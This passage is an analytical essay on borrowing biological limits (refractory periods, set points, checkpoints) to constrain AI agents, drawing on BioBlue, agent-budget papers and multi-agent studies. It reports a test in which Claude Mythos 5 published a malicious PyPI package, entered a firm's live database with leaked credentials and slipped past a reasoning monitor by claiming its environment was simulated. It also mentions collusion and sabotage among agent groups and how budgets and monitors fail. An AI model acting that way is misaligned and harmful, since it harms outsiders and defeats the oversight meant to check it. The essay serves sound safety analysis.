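The design also makes repetition look like greed. Because a model can only add to a level, any repeated response averaging more than about one unit per step keeps raising the level. In a run by GPT-4o mini, B was already 31 units too high at step 66, when the model began adding five at nearly every step. A system that ignored the levels and repeated its last answer would have done much the same. Even in the accelerating run, the amount added grows by five each time, which is an easy pattern to continue.

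Copying is one of four explanations in the February 2026 revision of *BioBlue*, and it fits the tendency of language models to repeat their own earlier actions. The others are that models default to maximising when uncertain, that training taught them to add goals linearly, and that long, monotonous tasks shift their internal state. The abstract of a later revision gives only the copying explanation, which leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one goal. The reward for eating cannot fully explain this, because the one-target game had the same reward and the models managed it.

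Two changes to the game could help distinguish a model that copies its earlier answers from one that maximises. The first is to let the model subtract as well as add, since a model that copies its earlier answers should then sometimes drive a level down. The second is to remove the history and show only the current state. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the tasks do not strictly require the history, so a model that fails only when it can see its earlier answers is probably copying them.

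*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A true maximiser should make mostly biased errors. In the two-target game, the models tended to overshoot, which looks like bias, but they overfed different levels in different trials, which looks like variance.

Measuring that division would require better statistics than *BioBlue* offers. It gives no overall scores, and Pihlakas and colleagues identified the failures mainly by reading logs. They defend this choice by arguing that averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different goals. That objection to averages is fair, but it doesn't apply to counting the runs in which either level went more than 50 units past its target. The share of such runs would be easy to calculate and would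 let readers compare models.

Such a comparison matters because both models are far weaker than the ones companies use for agents in late 2026, and the February revision still reports only those two. Evidence from other tasks suggests that more capable models get stuck less. In the biology benchmark by Koch and colleagues, a reviewing model assigned 31 to 51 failure tags to each of the three best models across the 20 tasks, and 102 to 117 to each of the two worst. But those tasks ended when the agent submitted its files, and none required a model to hold a level steady for 100 steps, so a strong score on them does not show that a model would pass the two-target game.

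### What a target in the prompt can do

A stated target is still useful. Both models used one successfully when it was the only goal, and for long stretches when there were two. A plain hint about balance also helped. For a short task with one clear quantity, such as "send 20 reminders and stop", a number in the instructions will often be enough, and anyone checking the work can use it to tell whether the task is finished.

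Stating a numerical target in a prompt does not force the model to keep to it. A thermostat is wired to switch the furnace off when a room gets too warm. A target in a prompt is only one piece of text among many, and after 50 steps it competes with 50 examples of what the model did before. In *BioBlue*, the models could see every reward, and the best-scoring action was also the one the designers wanted, but the models still drifted away from it.

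The target also has to come from someone other than the agent. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a slot-machine experiment by Seungpil Lee and colleagues in which models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

Training might do more than a prompt. The rewards in *BioBlue* were only text and did not change the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on concave or homeostatic rewards, so that balancing several goals earns the most reward, but their experiments do not test this. Training helped only partly when Schmied and colleagues used it to reduce a small model's repetition.

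In the meantime, the runtime can enforce the number stated in the prompt. Suppose it had refused any addition to a level already more than ten units above its target. In the run that reached 10,984, it would have allowed the ten units at step 10, which took B to 24, and refused every later addition until B had drifted back down. The deviation would probably have peaked at around 30. The rule does not depend on why the model went wrong, but it requires a reading of the level that the model cannot alter.

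## Does the evidence from biology carry over to AI agents?

The argument for borrowing limits from organisms begins with the claim that some biological processes would run out of control without them. The nerve impulse and the wave that circles a scarred heart are good evidence for that. The argument also assumes, with less support, that the limits in organisms have passed a relevant test, that AI agents run out of control for similar reasons, and that a limit built into a cell would still work in software.

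### What natural selection tested

Natural selection favours limits that help an animal leave descendants, whatever the animal does to others. A locust's nerve cells pause after every impulse and its body regulates its water and salts, yet a swarm of healthy locusts can strip a field. Preventing harm to others is one of the main reasons for limiting AI agents, but animals' limits did not evolve for that purpose.

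Natural selection can even favour the failure of a limit. Male antechinuses, mouse-sized marsupials from Australia, die soon after their first mating season. The negative feedback that normally limits stress hormones stops working in these males, which probably frees energy for mating but ruins their immune systems.

Natural selection also has little effect on what happens after an animal stops reproducing. Most heart attacks come late in life, which may help explain why the refractory period protects a healthy heart much better than a scarred one.

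Survivorship bias is another problem, because biologists mostly study lineages that are still alive. If many extinct animals had similar limits, those limits may have contributed less to the survivors' success than it seems.

Biologists can test what a limit does by breaking it, so they don't have to infer its function from the survival of the animals that have it. Blocking a nerve cell's potassium channels prolongs the impulse, and mutations that weaken inhibitory cells cause seizures. These results would be good evidence of what the limits do even if they had evolved recently. But the results don't establish that a mechanism is the best one available, or that strengthening it is safe. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths.

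Agent designs also compete with one another. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu describes three pressures on them: attacks, users' demand for harder tasks, and the cost of computing. Banu calls the parallel with evolution "suggestive rather than predictive", and none of the three pressures directly favors designs that avoid harming outsiders. An agent that resists attacks, finishes hard jobs and uses few tokens may still send hundreds of strangers the wrong invoice. Developers have to run trials that count such harm to find out whether a design causes it.

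### When one action is enough

Limiting the number of impulses a nerve cell fires limits their effect, because the impulses are small and nearly identical, and one more or less rarely matters. The same kind of limit would constrain an AI agent less reliably, since its tool calls range from reading a file to publishing software that strangers install.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and wait for its target to install it.

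Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

The run took 1,881 actions. The model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69 and published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450, after a long struggle to open an account. Each run in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so this one averaged about 55 to 190 actions an hour. The token bucket that would have held the ledger agent to 380 calls in its hour would hardly have slowed this run. A limit of ten actions an hour would have delayed the upload until the sixth day, giving people more time to notice, but any rate limit above zero still allows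 a single upload. Once the account existed, publishing took few actions, and the package then spread without any further action by the model.

A cap on the total would have worked here, partly by luck. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, stops each run after 100 calls to the model, 400 tool calls or 35 minutes. The cap on tool calls alone would have ended the Mythos 5 run almost a thousand actions before the upload. But if the model had found a working PyPI account early on, it could have published the package soon after action 70, within both caps on calls. (A rate limit combined with a deadline also acts as a total cap. At 40 actions an hour, even 34 hours would have allowed only 1,360.)

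Some evidence suggests that runaway activity has similar causes in agents and organisms. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it is already on it. The activity would then be sustained by its own effects, like a wave circling in the heart.

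However, this similarity supports checking an agent just before a dangerous step more than it supports limiting the number of steps. In cells, a checkpoint can stop DNA from being copied if it is damaged, and many cancers involve the loss of such checkpoints. Banu built a software version that compares an agent's stored configuration with a saved copy before each stage of work and stops the agent if the two differ. Banu's check would probably have let Mythos 5 continue because nothing had corrupted the model's configuration, so the check has to examine the action itself.

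Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case because it accepted a claim in the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A check is therefore more reliable if it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

Risk budgets face the same difficulty. Bilal and colleagues propose one alongside budgets for tool calls, tokens and time. Reading a file might use none of the risk budget, while uploading software to a public site might use all of it. Somebody has to decide how much each action uses, and the agent is a poor choice. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the run to action 81 and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure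 to between 1% and 2%, or less. Bilal and colleagues say developers should calibrate the risk threshold for each deployment instead of taking it from the language model.

Permissions are a simpler remedy. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agent runtimes, separates budgets from permissions, so a budget limits how much permitted work an agent can do but does not grant permission. It also warns that if the accounting fails after an action has affected the outside world, fixing the accounts cannot undo the effect.

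### A limit that is separate from the agent

A refractory period is part of the mechanism that produces the impulse, whereas an agent's rate limit is separate code that counts only what a developer has specified.

Limits on agents commonly fail to account for new sessions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. A cap of $20 per session might rarely have affected this legitimate project, even though its total cost was a thousand times the cap.

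Agents also differ from cells in how they multiply. Banu points out that starting an agent takes few resources and is reversible, unlike cell division. A cell has to gather enough material for two cells before it divides, which slows growth even when nothing else does. Agents have no comparable constraint, so the runtime has to limit fan-out. A capable agent may also find another route to its goal when a limit blocks one.

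Better accounting closes some of these gaps. In *Agent libOS*, the runtime counts each use of a resource against the process that used it and every process above it. If an agent limited to 100 tool calls starts ten helpers and allows each of them 50, the agent and its helpers can still make only 100 calls in total. When the runtime cannot tell whether a call went through, and has no better measurement, it counts the most the call could have used.

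A developer can also build the limit into the program that acts. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets and tests a remedy based on affine types, a feature of the programming language Rust. Code can use an affine value at most once. If permission to make a call is an affine value, Rust's compiler rejects any program that tries to use it twice, before the program runs. Few software limits come closer to a channel that cannot reopen until it has recovered.

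The limit's reliability still depends on how accurately it estimates what each call will cost. In the tests, a simplified Python version set aside too little for prompts that included tools. The Rust version measured the whole message and rejected the excessive call before it cost anything. Neither version covers commands that the agent runs outside the program.

The separation also has advantages. The refractory period and the impulse depend on the same channels, so a drug that changes one can change the other, which may be how the drugs in the arrhythmia trial caused harm. But a developer can lengthen a cooldown without altering the model. A counter in the runtime also still limits the model's actions when the model ignores its instructions, as the models in *BioBlue* did when they drifted past targets stated in their prompts.

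### What tight limits would cost

Even a limit that works can be too strict. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for embracing the resource constraints that AI developers usually try to overcome. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of what tight constraints could prevent. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had written out every step in a form that a computer could check.

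In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, an average of one every 31 seconds. If all the agents had shared a token bucket that added one permit every ten seconds, they could have taken about 95,000 actions, or three per theorem. Writing, checking and submitting a proof would have used all three, leaving none for a failed attempt.

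*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a later, far more intense run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens. That is 28,700 hours of agent time. With Codex's default cap of six open agents, the same amount of work would take about 200 days, although a smaller team might waste less effort on coordination.

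A monitor that counted only agents, tokens or actions could easily flag either project as a runaway by mistake. But Lean could check each proof, so the teams could measure progress separately from activity. In the later run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

Martin and colleagues relied mainly on restricting what the agents could do and reach. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access, and a single gateway carried its requests to the model, the shared files and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. Acting alone, Mythos 5 caused harm in fewer than 2,000 actions because it had the internet access these 1,000 agents lacked.

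Caps on team size can still be useful. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the September project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done, and adding more agents would probably have made this problem worse.

The effect of a cap on performance depends on the task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that teams did much better on tasks that could be split up and worse on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. According to figures Banu quotes from the same research, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, while teams scored 39% to 70% lower on a sequential planning task. A limit of one agent would therefore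 have lowered performance on the first task and raised it on the second.

Large teams of agents also need group-wide limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results. It also reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A cap on each agent's actions might not reveal any of these problems.

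Keeping some capacity in reserve makes a tight budget less damaging. An agent that runs out of actions halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. *Bounded Autonomy* sets aside 10% of an agent's tokens for recovery and allows at most three attempts. In *R³-Bench*, an agent that has used up its budget can still record and submit answers it has already found, because those actions don't count against the budget.

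### Where biological designs helped software agents

Cells also protect essential work when energy runs short. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) compared a budget modelled on this response, and other biological designs, with simpler rules. Once less than 10% of the budget remained, the runtime refused low-priority operations. In simulations with bursts of heavy demand, it completed every critical operation that arrived while resources were short. A plain counter, which served requests in order until the budget ran out, completed 39.8% of them. When demand was constant, the two did equally well.

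The comparison was not quite fair because the biological budget received five new units every ten steps, while the plain counter received none and could not recover once it was empty. Some of the difference may come from the refills rather than the priorities. A fairer comparison would have used a counter with the same refills and a fixed reserve for critical work, a design many engineers would have thought of without studying cells.

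Banu also added a layer that tracked how fast the budget was falling and cut back early, much as allostasis anticipates need. When demand rose gradually, this layer reduced the share of operations completed from 99.6% to 97.9%. It did not improve completion of critical operations, because the simpler version already completed all of them.

Another design copied quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a signalling molecule and respond together once enough of it has accumulated. Each software agent added a suspicion score to a shared total that decayed over time, and a high total set off an alarm. When 8 of 20 simulated agents were compromised throughout, the alarm was on 87% of the time, while a majority vote detected the problem only 0.5% of the time. The alarm never came on when no agents were compromised.

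But that vote required ten agents, and only eight were compromised, so it had almost no chance of detecting the problem. Under the simulation's own assumptions about how much suspicion each agent would report, a rule requiring three votes would have detected it more than 99% of the time, with a false alarm in about one time step in a thousand. The result is therefore weak evidence for copying bacteria.

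With good embeddings, the detector for stuck agents correctly classified 96% of steps in which an agent was settling on an answer, compared with 40% for a simple similarity check. On exact loops, the simple check was more accurate, at 94% compared with 57% for the detector.

The clearest success with a real model was a system named after DNA repair. Banu corrupted an agent's stored configuration during a task, and the system found and repaired all four errors in each of three repetitions. It did this by comparing the configuration with a saved copy, a method engineers have used for decades. On a code-review task that the model already completed perfectly, a version of the biologically inspired software with monitoring and a budget added about 1,300 tokens and 27 seconds.

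In the July paper, Banu draws narrower conclusions than readers might expect from the biological vocabulary. The designs were useful for organising code, but they did not beat random mutation at finding better agent set-ups. Rules that enforce something directly, such as restoring a saved configuration, worked every time, while rules that depend on interpreting a signal worked only when the signal was good. Dividing a task among several agents often worked less well than giving it to one capable model, unless the other agents had information that the model lacked.

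### What biology adds to control engineering

Engineers already had many of these limits. James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine in 1788, well over a century before Cannon coined "homeostasis". When the engine ran too fast, the governor reduced the steam. Hammel's equation for body temperature describes what engineers call proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the error. Even *Gubernaut*, the "homeostatic" controller for tone, takes what it calls a control-engineering position and treats the language model as a "plant", the engineers' term for the system being controlled.

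Control theory also provides numbers that biology cannot. For the agent that balanced a bank account using two-day-old statements, a short calculation gave the largest correction that would let the swings in the balance die out.

Engineers can also invent limits with no obvious biological model. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests a rule that reacts when an agent's prompt grows too quickly. At its strictest setting, the rule stops the agent if the prompt grows by more than 5,000 tokens in one turn. It also stops the agent if the growth is more than 2,000 tokens and more than twice the size of the first prompt. This could catch some retry loops in which every failure adds text to the next request, even if the number of calls looks normal.

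Biology is more useful for its examples of how limits fail. Control engineering works best when engineers can predict how the system will respond, and nobody can reliably predict whether an agent that meets a refusal will stop, reword its request or try another tool. Physicians and physiologists have long experience with limits in systems that nobody designed or fully understands. Re-entry suggested comparing an agent's cooldown with the time work takes to return to it, and Dravet syndrome suggested checking whether a limit would also slow the agent that catches mistakes. An engineer could have thought of both checks without biology, and would still have to test the resulting limits in software.

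The table compares the main mechanisms with their nearest engineered limits.

| Mechanism | What it bounds | Nearest engineered limit | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractory period | How often one cell fires | Cooldown | A compulsory pause caps the rate, and works better if it outlasts the action | A cell cannot act without triggering the pause, but an agent may have tools that the cooldown does not cover |
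| Inhibition between nerve cells | The activity of a group | Shared limit on all agents | Individual limits do not control the total | Inhibition responds to activity as it happens, while a shared cap is usually a fixed number |
| Habituation | The response to one repeated stimulus | Limit on duplicate calls | The runtime can block what repeats, leave other actions free and let the count fade | Language models tend to copy their own actions, and similar calls can have very different effects |
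| Set point | A state, such as body temperature | Target for a balance or backlog | Corrections should shrink near the target and be smaller when readings arrive late | A target does not cap the number of actions, and may demand more of them in an emergency |
| Allostasis | A state whose target changes with expected need | Scheduled or temporary change to a limit | It is better to raise a limit before expected work than after each overrun | A body pays for long periods of strain, but an agent can run at a raised limit without wearing out |
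| Ant foraging | How fast ants leave the nest | Token bucket that refills with results | Activity slows when success stops | An agent's results may arrive weeks late or be easy to fake |
| Needs that can be satisfied | The benefit of having more of one thing | Reward that levels off or falls | Nothing is gained by exceeding the target | A target in a prompt does not force a model to stop |
| Checkpoint before DNA copying | Whether an irreversible step goes ahead | Approval or automatic check before an action | The check belongs immediately before the step | A cell looks for damaged DNA, while the harm in an agent's action depends on its context |
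| Response to low energy | Less important activity during a shortage | Budget with a reserve | Urgent work and safe stopping need their own allowance | Somebody has to decide which of the agent's actions are urgent |
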